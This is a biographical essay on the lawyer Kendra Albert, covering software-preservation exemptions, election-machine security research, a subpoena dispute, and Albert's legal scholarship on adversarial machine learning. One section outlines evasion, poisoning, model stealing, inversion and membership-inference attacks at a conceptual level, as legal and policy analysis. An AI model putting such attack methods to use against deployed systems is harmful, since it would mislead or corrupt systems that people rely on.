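# Kendra Albert: technology lawyer, clinical teacher and writer on AI security law

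## Who is Kendra Albert, and how did they become a technology lawyer?

Kendra Albert (they/them) is an American technology lawyer and a partner in Albert Sellars LLP, a public interest technology and media law firm. Before founding the firm, they spent seven years practising and teaching at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, according to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society. Since 2018 they have also written about how the law applies to attacks on machine learning systems, with the security researcher Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and others. On their personal website, they call themself "a recovering academic" and say their work mostly concerns digital technology and power, especially in relation to gender and sexuality.

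People who look for weaknesses in an AI system are usually working on someone else's computer. They send it inputs its owner never planned for, which the owner's terms of service may forbid. Whether they break the law depends largely on an anti-hacking act from 1986 and a copyright provision from 1998, both of which Congress passed long before such systems existed. The First Amendment's protection of speech is also relevant. A lawyer with years of practice in speech, copyright and computer security already knows these laws and where they are vague. In *Kendra Albert shares their Cyberlaw Clinic story*, a Harvard Law School interview for the Clinic's twentieth anniversary, Albert said that computer security and software preservation, two technically complicated fields they like to work in, involve much of the same law.

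### Stage lighting, Agent Orange and broken links

Albert's first degree, from Carnegie Mellon University, combined drama and history. The Cyberlaw Clinic's staff biography lists the drama half as lighting design. CopyrightX's *Kendra Albert* records that the thesis was about the science that parties used in mass lawsuits over Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. The thesis was closer to Albert's later work, which also involves fitting technical facts that few lawyers understand into legal categories written without those facts in mind.

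Before law school, Albert worked as a research associate for Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, at what was then the Berkman Center. The best-known result was a study of broken citations, *Perma* (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014). By the 2000s, many of the footnotes that lawyers and judges used to support their claims pointed to web pages. *Perma* distinguishes "link rot", where the address no longer returns anything, from "reference rot", where the page still loads but the cited material has gone or changed. One example of reference rot involved a web address that Justice Samuel Alito cited in a 2011 case about video games. Someone took over the address and posted a message teasing readers about the transience of links.

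The team gathered every link in three Harvard law journals and in all published Supreme Court opinions, checked them automatically, and then had research assistants open pages to see whether they matched the footnotes. Of the 555 Supreme Court links, 353 loaded, but only 277, about half the total, still led to the cited material. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig reported that between 27 and 34 percent of the sampled journal links still worked.

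That journal figure probably overstates how many links were broken, because the team sampled each type of server response separately, which gave dead links a larger share of the sample than they had in the journals. Between 60 and 67 percent of the links loaded, and 64 to 68 percent of those still held the right material, so roughly 39 to 45 percent of all the links were intact and more than half were broken. The Supreme Court count does not have this problem, because the assistants opened every link that loaded.

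Their solution was Perma.cc, a service that archives a web page when an author cites it. The author submits the address, and the service saves a dated copy and returns a permanent link for the footnote. In the design the three described, the link takes readers to the original page if it still works and to the saved copy if it doesn't. Libraries around the world share the copies and run the system together so that the archive can outlast any one institution. In *Perma*, a short blog post, Albert (2013) argued that the change had to start with libraries and journals before reaching the courts.

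According to the Clinic's biography, Albert "helped found" Perma.cc. That seems right if it refers to the research and the proposal. According to the 2014 article, Harvard's Library Innovation Lab built the service. The list of contributors in the Lab's *Perma.cc* includes Zittrain but not Albert.

Albert also became the first head teaching fellow of CopyrightX, a free online version of the copyright course that Professor William Fisher taught at Harvard. CopyrightX began in 2013 (Fisher, 2014, *CopyrightX*). The first run had 500 online participants, most of them not lawyers, in twenty discussion groups of 25, according to Harvard Law School's *CopyrightX Assessment*. Under a later job description, the Berkman Klein Center's *Teaching Copyright*, each teaching fellow leads an 80-minute live discussion every week and writes or revises a case study. The role was useful practice for Albert,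 who later explained statutes to engineers.

### Law school and the first clients

Albert earned their law degree (JD) at Harvard in 2016. While studying, they interned at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, and at two non-profits: the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which litigates over civil liberties online, and the consumer group Public Citizen. At Public Citizen they worked with Paul Alan Levy, much of whose practice involves defending people who write under pseudonyms when someone subpoenas their identity. Albert later took on such cases too.

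Albert worked with EFF on section 1201, the part of US copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. For example, a video game might contact its publisher's server each time it starts. If the publisher switches the server off, a player who paid for the game breaks a digital lock by altering it to skip that check, even if they only want to play it. The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions to the law every three years, and Albert and EFF requested and won one for archiving and continuing to play video games. Albert's *Gig Work and the Digital Security Divide* lists a March 2016 talk on an earlier stage of the same dispute, when the game company Blizzard shaped the law by pursuing people who ran unofficial Warcraft servers or used bots to play World of Warcraft.

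Albert joined the Cyberlaw Clinic as a student in the spring of 2016, their last term. In a law school clinic, students handle real clients' matters, usually for free, under lawyers who are responsible for the work. In the anniversary interview, Albert recalled advising the law school on computer security and changes to its clinics' IT system, working for a technology policy group on security and "hacking back" (breaking into an intruder's computer in return), and doing trademark work with Andy Sellars.

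The difference between a client with a problem and a research question stayed with Albert. They told Harvard Law School that as a teacher they lean, perhaps more than their colleagues, towards projects in which somebody has a particular legal need, because students care more about an answer that a person is waiting for.

After graduating Albert spent a year at Zeitgeist Law, a small technology firm in San Francisco, where they advised clients on their risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). This is the main US federal anti-hacking statute. Prosecutors enforce it, and private parties can sue under it. Two of its provisions matter most for AI:

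- The access provision, section 1030(a)(2)(C), forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Guessing a former colleague's password and reading their email is a plain case.
- The damage provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), forbids knowingly sending code or commands that intentionally damage a computer. Damage includes making a system unavailable, so someone who floods a shop's website with traffic until it goes down can violate this provision without reading a single file.

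The Act never defines "authorization". It is easy to tell an employee with a password from an intruder without one, but harder to say whether someone is authorized when they type something unwelcome into a service open to the public.

Albert returned to the Cyberlaw Clinic to teach in August 2017, as the Clinic announced in *Welcoming Kendra Albert and Kicking Off the 2017-18 Academic Year!* (2017). Two pieces of work from the year in San Francisco each show a habit of thought that Albert kept.

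### Legal talismans

In October 2016 Albert gave a lunchtime talk at Harvard on the legal vocabulary of online platforms. As the Berkman Klein Center's *Beyond Legal Talismans* (2016) described the puzzle, people think of online speech as unregulated, yet platforms' own rules prohibit "defamation" and "incitement". Both terms come from American case law, though the companies that use them are not courts.

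Albert called such words "legal talismans". In *HLS Graduate Explores Discriminatory History Of Popularly Cited Legal Terms*, a report for the student newspaper, Engelmayer and Wang (2016) define a legal talisman as "a legal term of art, out of place", which someone invokes to make or justify a decision that involves no formal legal process. "Free speech" is the simplest example. The First Amendment restrains governments, and a private company may ban whom it likes. A platform that cites free speech as its reason for not banning an abusive user is using the authority of constitutional law to justify a business decision.

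Albert also pointed out in the talk that the law once treated it as defamation to call a woman an adulterer, a straight person gay or a white person black. By this argument, a platform that copies the word "defamation" into its rules also brings in the old prejudices, and people don't notice because the word sounds neutral. "The power of the words is what makes them dangerous," Albert said.

The first claim is stronger. It rests only on the fact that a platform has no judge, no rules of evidence and often no appeal, so using the legal word implies a procedure that doesn't exist. The second doesn't fit easily with the first, because if "defamation" in a company's rules no longer matches its legal meaning, it's not obvious how the word's legal history still affects those rules. It might if moderators share the old judges' assumptions about which accusations ruin a person, but Engelmayer and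 Wang's examples come from the law, not from moderators' decisions.

Albert developed the idea further in 2022, distinguishing talismans from a looser kind of borrowing in remarks to the magazine *Mother Jones* that appear in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why Does Every Tech Company Want to Democratize Something* (2022). They said "democratize" has no settled legal definition, so a company can make it mean anything while still suggesting civic participation.

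A year later, in *Imagine a Community*, Albert (2023) discussed Facebook's name for its speech rules, "community standards". The phrase comes from *Roth v. United States*, the 1957 case in which the Supreme Court told juries to judge obscenity by "contemporary community standards". The justices then disagreed for years over whether they had meant the nation or the town, and in 1973 a majority gave up on a national standard. Albert leaves open whether Facebook meant the allusion. The argument doesn't depend on it, because a company that writes one set of rules for many countries faces the same question of which community's standards to apply.

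### The lost laptop

The other piece was an article on computer security for lawyers, which Albert circulated as a draft in August 2016 and published in June 2017 in the *Green Bag*, a law journal that favors entertaining articles. Albert (2016) explained the motive in *New Paper*. Lawyers outside the technology world often didn't understand what encryption does or what "social engineering" is (tricking a person into giving up access). They couldn't leave the subject to the IT department, because protecting client data is one of a lawyer's core ethical duties.

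Albert's main advice in the article was that most lawyers should worry less about well-funded hackers breaking into the firm's network than about "the lost laptop, the chatty partner, and the reused password". Security professionals would call this threat modelling, which means working out who is likely to cause harm, and how, before choosing a defence. Encrypting a laptop's disk stops a thief from reading the files, and using a different password for each account stops a breach at an online shop from exposing the firm's email. Albert said the draft was not for activists, or for lawyers whom governments actively target, because no security advice fits everybody.

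Albert (2017), in *Computer Security for Lawyers Now Out in the Green Bag*, described the article as condensed advice, not a "dumbed down version", and thanked several security specialists for comments, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. The article won a "Best Legal Hack" award from DC Legal Hackers, according to USENIX's *Kendra Albert*. In a 2018 talk, Albert and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, then a doctoral student at Columbia, discussed gig workers, whom such advice tends to miss. Many security tools are designed for people with a well-meaning employer who sets permissions and answers questions, and gig workers have no such employer.

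### Attacks on machine learning

In 2018, Albert entered the field of adversarial machine learning, the study of how machine learning systems can be deliberately misled, corrupted, copied or made to reveal data, and how to defend them. Spammers who write "fr3e m0ney" to get past an email filter are a simple example of such attackers. Five kinds of attack recur in the legal papers.

- Perturbation, or evasion, changes an input slightly so that a finished model misreads it, as when a few stickers on a stop sign make a car's camera see a speed limit.
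- Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, for instance by marking thousands of junk emails as "not spam".
- Model stealing means putting many questions to a model and using the answers to build a copy.
- Model inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to the data behind it, such as a recognisable face from a face recognition system.
- Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, the answer reveals a diagnosis.

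Engineers chose these names, which don't determine how the law treats the acts they describe. "Stealing" a model through its public interface may or may not be theft or a breach of contract, and putting a sticker on a road sign doesn't involve breaking into a computer.

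## What did they do at the Cyberlaw Clinic, and what do they do in private practice?

Albert's main job was teaching, and they wrote about attacks on machine learning alongside it. They came back to the Cyberlaw Clinic in 2017 as a clinical fellow, became a clinical instructor in 2019 and left in 2024. According to their website, Albert has also lectured in Harvard's programme on women, gender and sexuality, teaching classes on gender and technology and on transgender rights.

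### Teaching with real clients

A clinical teacher has to make sure the client's work is done properly while letting the student do it themself, often for the first time. Albert told Harvard Law School that they thought of this as "support and challenge". A new group of students arrived every three months, and Albert was prouder of getting better at working with them than of any particular case.

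Albert called themself a "militant generalist", a phrase they took from a former boss, and admitted that they were sometimes only "an hour and a half ahead of the students". Albert thought this was realistic, because practising lawyers also get problems they have never handled. Students had to master the client's field as well as the law.

Very little of this happened in court. Almost all of Albert's litigation work was advice to people who might become defendants, such as someone answering a cease-and-desist letter. Albert listed one such client, Paul Kruczynski, in a conference biography. Instagram had sent him a takedown letter over his web address, dontuseinstagram.com. Albert hoped to stay out of court, since a lawsuit usually meant something had gone wrong for the client. Such advice rarely leaves a public record, so the Clinic's best-documented matters aren't necessarily typical of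 Albert's work.

### Old software behind digital locks

From 2017 the Clinic represented the Software Preservation Network (SPN), which works to keep old software usable. The obstacle to that work was section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks.

A library may own a lawful copy of an old program that won't start without a floppy disk, a hardware key or a reply from a server that no longer exists. Breaking that lock violates section 1201 even if the copying it allows is lawful. The library often can't get permission, because nobody knows who owns the rights or because an owner with nothing left to sell has no reason to negotiate. Losing the program can also mean losing the work people made with it. *A Victory for Software Preservation* (Albert, 2018) gives the example of AutoCAD, a design program whose current versions can't open old files. Albert acknowledged that rights holders might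 never sue a library for breaking a lock, but argued that the threat of a lawsuit was enough to deter librarians.

The Clinic spent a year on the request, which SPN made with the Library Copyright Alliance, and students from several semesters worked on it. Most opponents agreed that preservation was worthwhile but thought the proposal too broad, so SPN offered to leave out software that people could still reasonably buy. In October 2018 the Librarian of Congress granted most of what SPN wanted. Libraries, archives and museums could now break the locks on lawfully acquired software, including video games, to preserve it, on the condition that they didn't distribute it outside their premises. Albert and a student, Kee Young Lee, then wrote a guide for preservationists, which Cyberlaw Clinic (2018) announced that winter. The second edition is Albert and Lee (2022), *A Preservationist's Guide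 to the DMCA Exemption for Software Preservation*.

Under the premises condition, a scholar had to travel to wherever the copy was. In the next round, the Cyberlaw Clinic asked the Copyright Office to remove the condition, and a student attorney was among the witnesses. The Librarian relaxed it for other software in 2021 but kept it for video games.

Albert argued for the games again at a Zoom hearing on 18 April 2024. Albert's clients had offered a compromise, under which a member of staff would review each request to confirm it was for scholarship, teaching or research. The transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), records the objections of Steve Englund, the lawyer for the games industry's trade body, the Entertainment Software Association. He said a library could meet the requirement with a checkbox and an employee who glanced at it, and warned of an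 "online arcade" where people would play old games for fun. A government lawyer asked whether the association's members would come closer to agreeing if users needed an academic affiliation. Englund called that progress, but doubted that any combination of limits would currently win their support. Albert replied that, in that case, there was "literally nothing" the libraries could do.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the premises rule stopped research. Robert Rotstein, who represented several groups of rights holders, said the scholars' problem was travel and had nothing to do with digital locks. Laine Nooney, a historian of video games at New York University, answered that the nearest suitable collection was a five- to six-hour drive away and that a game could take 60 to 100 hours to play. Nooney had managed to work there only twice, even with a university paying.

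On lost sales, Phil Salvador of the Video Game History Foundation said that 87 percent of historical games were out of print and that companies tended to re-release those with popular appeal. Two companies that re-release games had written in support of the libraries. A lawyer for the body that licenses DVD locks discounted their letters because the companies weren't the games' publishers and had their own commercial reasons for wanting access.

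The libraries had better evidence on sales because they had statements from companies that make money from re-releases. Englund could point to members of the public who had told the Office they wanted to play old games, but wanting to play a game for free doesn't show that someone would otherwise have bought it. Albert was less convincing on whom the libraries would turn away. Albert's examples were someone who wanted to put a whole game on YouTube or play it at a party, and they called the review "a standard, not a rule". Albert had a good reason to avoid a stricter test, since requiring a university post would exclude independent scholars. But a flexible standard depends on how strictly each library applies it, and Englund was worried about careless libraries. Salvador's best answer was that probably fewer than ten American institutions were building serious game collections for research.

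The libraries lost in October 2024, when the Librarian adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Video Game History Foundation's *Statement on the DMCA 2024 triennial review ruling* (2024) explained that the recommendations included more than two dozen exemptions, but none for remote access to games. The Register accepted that remote access could become a loophole for an online arcade and hurt re-releases, according to an Ars Technica report in infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024).

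### Voting machines

In 2015, through the same three-yearly process, the Librarian had already exempted good-faith security research, which means testing a system's software to find and fix its flaws. Organisers of the Voting Village relied on that exemption. The Village is a room at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, where anyone can try to break into election equipment. DEF CON bought most of the machines second-hand, on eBay and at government surplus auctions.

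The exemption covers digital locks but doesn't cancel a contract. Before the August 2018 event, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a leading voting machine manufacturer, warned the organisers that unauthorized use of its software would violate its licence agreements, according to the partisan site Daily Kos (*Voting machine maker ES&S obstructs independent testing of election security*). In a public statement, Voting Village (2018) called the company's threats "vague and unsupportable" and said it had hired the Cyberlaw Clinic and the non-profit Protect Democracy to advise it. Albert later named the Village among their own clients.

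ES&S also objected on safety grounds. Its chief executive, Tom Burt, told a group of senators that sharing information could be irresponsible and "may jeopardize the integrity of elections", according to a CyberScoop interview with the company. A published flaw can help an attacker if nobody fixes it before the next vote.

The organisers published their findings that September, leaving out some details. Blaze, Braun and colleagues (2018), in *DEF CON 26 Voting Village*, reported that an attacker could break into an ES&S ballot-counting machine, used by election officials in 23 states, over a network. Researchers working for the state of Ohio had told ES&S about a second flaw in the machine in 2007, and it was still there eleven years later. That is a strong reason to publish, since telling the manufacturer privately hadn't worked.

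The tests are less useful for judging how easily someone could attack a real election. In an article that Blaze and colleagues reprinted in the report, California's chief election official, Alex Padilla, pointed out that nobody leaves voting machines open on tables for hours on election day. He still thought officials had plenty to learn from the hackers.

Albert and the cryptographer Sunoo Park wrote *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* for most security researchers, who don't have a famous conference or two legal teams behind them. The Clinic and EFF published it together in October 2020, and the Berkman Klein Center described it as pragmatic guidance for an uncertain legal landscape.

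The Voting Village shows how several of these risks can arise at once. Testing a machine you own raises fewer questions under the CFAA than testing one in use at a county office. Breaking a digital lock to read the software raises questions under section 1201, and clicking "I agree" may bind the researcher to a contract that forbids testing altogether. Legal advice is therefore more useful before a test, when the researcher can still buy a machine or read the licence, than after it.

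### The Proctorio subpoena

Companies can also put pressure on people who only talk about a researcher's findings. Proctorio sells software that uses face detection, eye tracking and recordings to look for cheating when students take exams at home. In September 2020 Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, examined the software and criticised it on Twitter, with links to excerpts of its code. Proctorio used copyright takedown notices against his posts. EFF sued on his behalf in April 2021, and Proctorio countersued, claiming among other things that he had harmed its business with false statements.

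Johnson had also retweeted two posts from Fight for the Future, a digital rights group campaigning to ban such software. Although the group wasn't part of the lawsuit, Proctorio subpoenaed it in November 2021. The company wanted every document the group had about the online proctoring industry, as Fight for the Future (2022) reported. It also wanted the group's communications with EFF, which had represented the group in other matters, and with Ian Linkletter, a Canadian critic whom Proctorio was suing separately.

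The group handed over all the correspondence with Johnson that it still had and objected to the rest. Proctorio then dropped three of its five demands, but still wanted everything since January 2018 that related to the company. In February 2022, Albert and their colleague Mason Kortz asked a federal court in Massachusetts to block that demand. Three students helped draft Fight for the Future's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Quash or Modify Subpoena* (2022).

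Albert and Kortz started with the First Amendment, which protects people's right to organise around shared beliefs. Courts have held that this right covers planning a campaign in private, so a company that wants to see the plans needs a stronger reason than usual. The group had also invited students to send in their experiences with exam software. Proctorio offered to let only its lawyers see such material, but that might not reassure students who had trusted the group.

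They then argued that the documents were irrelevant because Proctorio's claim of false statements depended on what Johnson knew or intended, and memos he had never seen couldn't show that. They also accused Proctorio of using one lawsuit to collect material for another. They joked about fishing expeditions throughout the motion and closed by asking the court "not to take the bait".

The argument is hard to answer on the question of what Johnson knew. It's weaker against Proctorio's other allegation, that Johnson and the group had acted together, since people who coordinate with an outsider often discuss it among themselves. Albert and Kortz also disclosed in a footnote that Johnson and a staff member had exchanged some messages that disappeared automatically, so the surviving correspondence was incomplete. Proctorio might have had a case for seeing internal documents about Johnson, but it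 asked an organisation with fewer than ten full-time employees for far more than that.

Johnson and Proctorio then settled. According to EFF, both dropped their claims and his tweets stayed up. In Proctorio's *Legal Update*, the company and Johnson said they were working towards the same goals. The subpoena was part of that lawsuit, so after the settlement Proctorio no longer had a case in which to use the documents.

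### Speech, sex and data

Albert also wanted to change who gets to practise First Amendment law. In 2019 they founded the Initiative for a Representative First Amendment, which gave money and support to law students from backgrounds underrepresented in the field. It began as a fellowship programme, and Albert directed it until summer 2024, working with Jasjot Kaur. It also held public events on subjects such as policing, the harassment of journalists and careers in free speech law. In May 2024 it hosted ComstockCon, a conference about the Comstock Act, an 1873 obscenity law, and its connection to current attacks on bodily autonomy.

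Much of Albert's legal scholarship concerns FOSTA/SESTA, a 2018 federal law that made online platforms more liable for content about sex trafficking and prostitution. Albert wrote *FOSTA in Legal Context* with Elizabeth Brundige and Lorelei Lee. It compares the law with two older ones, the Mann Act and the Travel Act, that prosecutors already used against prostitution across state lines. A later essay, *Five Reflections from Five Years of FOSTA/SESTA*, describes what Albert learned from working with sex workers after the law passed. Albert also studied "smart scales" with the engineer Maggie Delano. These scales estimate body fat and ask users to choose between male and female, which leaves non-binary people without a correct answer.

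Albert and Delano extended that argument to machine learning on health records in *Sex Trouble* (2022), which names three mistakes. "Sex/gender slippage" means using the two words interchangeably. "Sex confusion" arises because a column labelled "sex" can hold different things, such as the sex on a birth certificate, the marker on a current ID or a clerk's guess. "Sex obsession" is the assumption that sex assigned at birth is what matters for almost every medical question. For example, hormone levels affect the normal range for some blood tests, so a transgender man on testosterone may get a misleading result from a model whose only information about his sex is the "F" on his record. More data of the same kind won't solve this, because the model can't recover a distinction the hospital never recorded.

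### Albert Sellars LLP

After leaving the Clinic in 2024, Albert went into practice with Andrew Sellars, a colleague from trademark work they had done as a student. Sellars had also dealt with section 1201, and in 2015 he announced an exemption for research on the safety and security of medical devices, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Andy Sellars*. The two founders joke on their firm's website that all its lawyers have "embarked upon a years-long campaign to fix a law that sucks".

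Albert Sellars is based in Boston and represents individuals, organisations and coalitions that use technology to help people, expose risks or challenge the powerful. Its work covers speech, privacy, copyright, newsgathering and the CFAA. The founders list software preservation, encryption and protection against surveillance among their services, along with "software and platform investigation", which they explain as "poking at software and systems" to understand how they work and affect the world. SPN, the Voting Village and Fight for the Future would all fit that list. Albert still has a tie to Harvard, as the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Team* page for spring 2026 lists them as an adviser.

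The firm's home page doesn't name any clients or mention AI. Someone who tests a chatbot for security flaws would still need the kind of help the firm offers, and the public would probably never hear about advice that worked.

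## How did they come to work on attacks on AI, and why do they call that work political?

Albert's first paper on attacks on machine learning appeared in October 2018, a little over a year after they returned to the Cyberlaw Clinic. The lead author was Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The other co-authors were David O'Brien and Salomé Viljoen. There seems to be no published account of how the four met, but all had posts at the Berkman Klein Center, O'Brien as a senior researcher and Viljoen as a fellow. Siva Kumar knew the attacks, and Albert had advised clients on anti-hacking and copyright law. One of Siva Kumar's research questions at the center, according to its *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, concerns the policy, political and legal consequences of AI safety.

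Jonathon Penney and Bruce Schneier joined for the 2020 papers. Penney, a legal scholar at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, had already co-written human rights proposals for companies whose technology governments can misuse. Schneier, the cryptographer who had commented on Albert's security guide for lawyers, was at the Harvard Kennedy School. The group of four wrote about the politics of these attacks and about researchers' legal risks, and spoke at Black Hat, a large security conference, in 2021. Albert told SC Media there that such an attack is "much more like playing Go Fish", a card game in which players learn what their opponents hold by asking them, "than it is like hacking a computer", because the attacker doesn't need access to any part of the machine.

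### Which attacks the law reaches

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues wrote *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) for engineers with no legal training. They took attacks from the technical literature and worked out which laws, if any, applied to each. In 2016, after researchers showed that they could copy a commercial model by sending it questions, one of the affected companies had replied that intellectual property law would still deter thieves. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought this common assumption might well be wrong.

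The easiest case is an attacker who intercepts and alters a model while someone downloads it over an unencrypted connection. The CFAA covers this tampering whether the file contains a model or a spreadsheet.

The CFAA is harder to apply to poisoning. In one experiment, researchers corrupted a healthcare dataset and changed the doses for a tenth of the patients by 359 percent. A prosecutor could use the CFAA's damage provision by arguing that the poisoned records were "code" and the disrupted model was the damage. That argument works less well for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. If a company invites the public to teach its system, it's hard to say when an unwelcome message becomes an attack, or when the system counts as damaged.

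For perturbation, Siva Kumar and colleagues gave the example of a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger sum. They suggested that the image becomes code when the computer converts it, and that the bank's lost money is the damage. They applied the same reasoning to stickers on a stop sign, treating the self-driving car as the computer. This is the weakest part of their analysis, because the CFAA defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and treats a victim's costs separately, as "loss". The bank's software works as well after the fraud as before, so a prosecutor would have to argue that a wrong reading is itself harm to data. Wire fraud, which the four expected prosecutors to add, fits the cheque much better.

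Copyright protects less than the company in the 2016 dispute assumed. It covers how programmers write their code, but not what the code does. Someone who copies a model by querying it never sees the original code and will almost certainly end up with different code that does the same job, so they probably haven't infringed copyright. Trade secret law might help an owner who took reasonable precautions. Terms of service can forbid copying, but they bind only the people who agreed to them, so they do little to stop others from using the copy once a thief has published it.

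Whether a company could win a copyright claim over model inversion depends on what the attacker recovers. US copyright law doesn't protect facts, however much they cost to collect, so a claim over reconstructed measurements would probably fail. The company would have a better case over photographs or recordings.

The last scenario concerned liability for an injury caused by a consumer drone that a misleading image had confused. The victim might sue the manufacturer for negligence, but any image recognition system that makes some mistakes will be open to such attacks, and the industry had no agreed standard for how much protection was reasonable. The manufacturer might also have taken its model from academics, converted it to work with other software and run it on a commercial cloud service. Courts had generally not held software companies liable for attacks on their products, and Siva Kumar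 and colleagues didn't try to predict whom a court would blame for the injury.

They ended with three requests to researchers. The first was for common benchmarks for attacks and defences, and a way to rank threats by likelihood and harm, which would help courts judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. The second was for systems that keep logs and raise alarms, so that investigators can trace an attacker. The third was to think about civil liberties, because the same attacks could help people. Their example was a dissident in a totalitarian state who wears 3D-printed glasses to avoid face recognition.

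### Protesters and bank robbers

The request about civil liberties took up one paragraph in 2018, but it became the whole subject of *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020). Albert and the three co-authors presented the paper at an online workshop on 26 April 2020. They used "political" to mean that a technical choice can give some people more power and leave others with fewer options, even if nobody intends it.

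They took this idea from Langdon Winner, a political theorist who wrote in 1980 about the low bridges over the parkways between New York City and Long Island. In his account, the bridges were too low for buses and so kept out people who relied on public transport, many of them poor and not white. Other scholars dispute the story. Albert and colleagues cite a 1999 article by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper whose title places the bridges among "urban legends", but they don't mention the dispute. The dispute doesn't affect their argument, which depends on what machine learning does.

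They explained this with James C. Scott's idea of "legibility". Scott described how states replaced local customs about land and names, which only neighbours understood, with standard records that a distant official could read. Face recognition can do the same to a crowd by turning thousands of strangers into a list of names. The people in the crowd rarely have a say in this. Clearview AI, which collected photos from the public internet to identify almost anyone, required people to send it a picture of their government ID to opt out.

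Security engineers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker and assume that attackers should be stopped. But a face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that stops one also stops the other. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme in 2019 to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived", the four asked who DARPA expected to deceive these systems.

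They gave three examples of attacks that could do some good:

- Membership inference could tell someone that a face recognition company had used their photo, which they may need to know before they can sue.
- Perturbation could let a photographer publish pictures of a protest without software identifying the people in them.
- Model inversion could help reveal whether a lender's secret model takes account of race or gender.

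The lending example is the least convincing. The four describe retrieving the model itself, which is closer to model stealing. An auditor can also sometimes find discrimination without any attack, by submitting applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

They also worried about an arms race, which they described in four steps:

1. A state uses face recognition against a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks.
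2. The state gets software that recognises partly covered faces, and the protesters wear clothes with patterns that confuse it.
3. The state strengthens its software with a toolkit that the Chinese company Baidu has released, and the protesters switch to 3D-printed glasses.
4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

The four admitted that this story might seem far-fetched. It also doesn't clearly support their emphasis on defences. The protesters' latest trick pushes the state to its next step each time, so someone could use the same story to argue against publishing attacks.

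A later paper, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), argues that there can't be an arms race between facial recognition and tools that subtly alter people's photos before they post them. These tools are meant to make a model trained on the photos fail to recognise those people. Once a photo is online, its owner can't update the protection, but a company can keep the photo and use a better model on it later. The protection therefore has to beat every future model, because the company only needs to succeed once. Recorded footage of a protest seems to raise the same problem, since glasses that work on the day may not work when the police rerun the video two years later. The paper concludes that people need legislation rather than better tools.

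### Remedies from the spyware trade

Albert and colleagues borrowed their remedies from efforts to control commercial spyware, which Penney had studied and which authoritarian governments had used against activists. They proposed that companies selling machine learning systems commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, refuse customers with bad human rights records, and not help customers strengthen systems against protesters. Products would record how people used and attacked them, and might switch themselves off when they detected misuse. Albert and colleagues didn't ask engineers to stop building defences, but they did want them to ask where their work would end up.

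Albert and colleagues conceded that voluntary measures had limited success in stopping abuses of spyware. A company that makes its money from authoritarian governments has little reason to adopt them, and the proposals would not force it to.

Refusing customers is still the most useful idea, because the value of a defence depends on who is using it. In the 2018 dosage example, a defence against poisoning protects patients, and a bank's customers benefit when its software is harder to fool. Membership inference could help someone sue a face recognition company, but it can also expose a patient's diagnosis. Engineers can't build a defence that works for hospitals and fails for the secret police, but a company can choose which of them to sell to. Refusal only works if there is a sale, and in the arms race the state uses a toolkit that Baidu has already released.

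Logging attacks could harm protesters. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted logs so that investigators could trace attackers and eventually prosecute them. In 2020, Albert and colleagues suggested logs as a way to make abuse harder. But if a city's cameras record every attempt to fool them, the log shows when and where people wore the glasses, and the government the protesters are hiding from would most likely hold that log. Giving the logs to an independent body, or recording only what the operator does, would reduce the danger, but neither paper proposes either limit.

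### Glasses tested on three people

By the end of 2020, several members of the group had heard from advocates who wanted to use these techniques in dangerous situations. This raised the question of whether the hats, shirts and glasses worked, which Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar studied with Maggie Delano, the engineer who had worked with Albert on smart scales, and Afsaneh Rigot of the free speech organisation Article 19. The five contributed equally, and they thanked Schneier for his support.

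In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), Albert, Delano and colleagues reviewed seven studies of things people can wear to avoid cameras. They looked only at how the researchers had tested the items on real people, not at the studies' results on digital images.

| What people wore | Number of people tested | What the study reported about them |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Unknown | Nothing |
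| Cap with infrared lights | 1 | Nothing |
| Cap with a printed patch | 10 | Age and gender |
| T-shirt | 5 | Gender |
| "Invisibility cloak" clothing | 1 | Nothing |
| Glasses | 3 | Age, gender and race |
| Glasses, in another study | 5 | Nothing |

The six studies with known numbers tested only 25 people in total. Two tested one person each, and the other four tested between three and ten. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) understated this when it reported that the samples were usually only one or two people. The test subjects were often the researchers or their friends and colleagues, and the clothing studies rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how they wore the clothes.

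The results on digital images can't make up for this. The team that made the printed patch tested it mostly by pasting it into existing photos. They also tested it in person, but Albert and colleagues couldn't tell how the team had controlled that test or who took part. The team still suggested that the patch might defeat real security systems.

None of the seven studies discussed consent or ethics board approval, and only one discussed possible harm to participants. In that study, the researchers pointed infrared lights at someone's face and said they had avoided recruiting many volunteers because of the medical risk. Albert and colleagues wrote that US researchers must by law consult an ethics board when they study human subjects. That is too broad, because the law mainly covers research that the federal government funds or regulates, although many universities apply the same rules to all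 research on human subjects.

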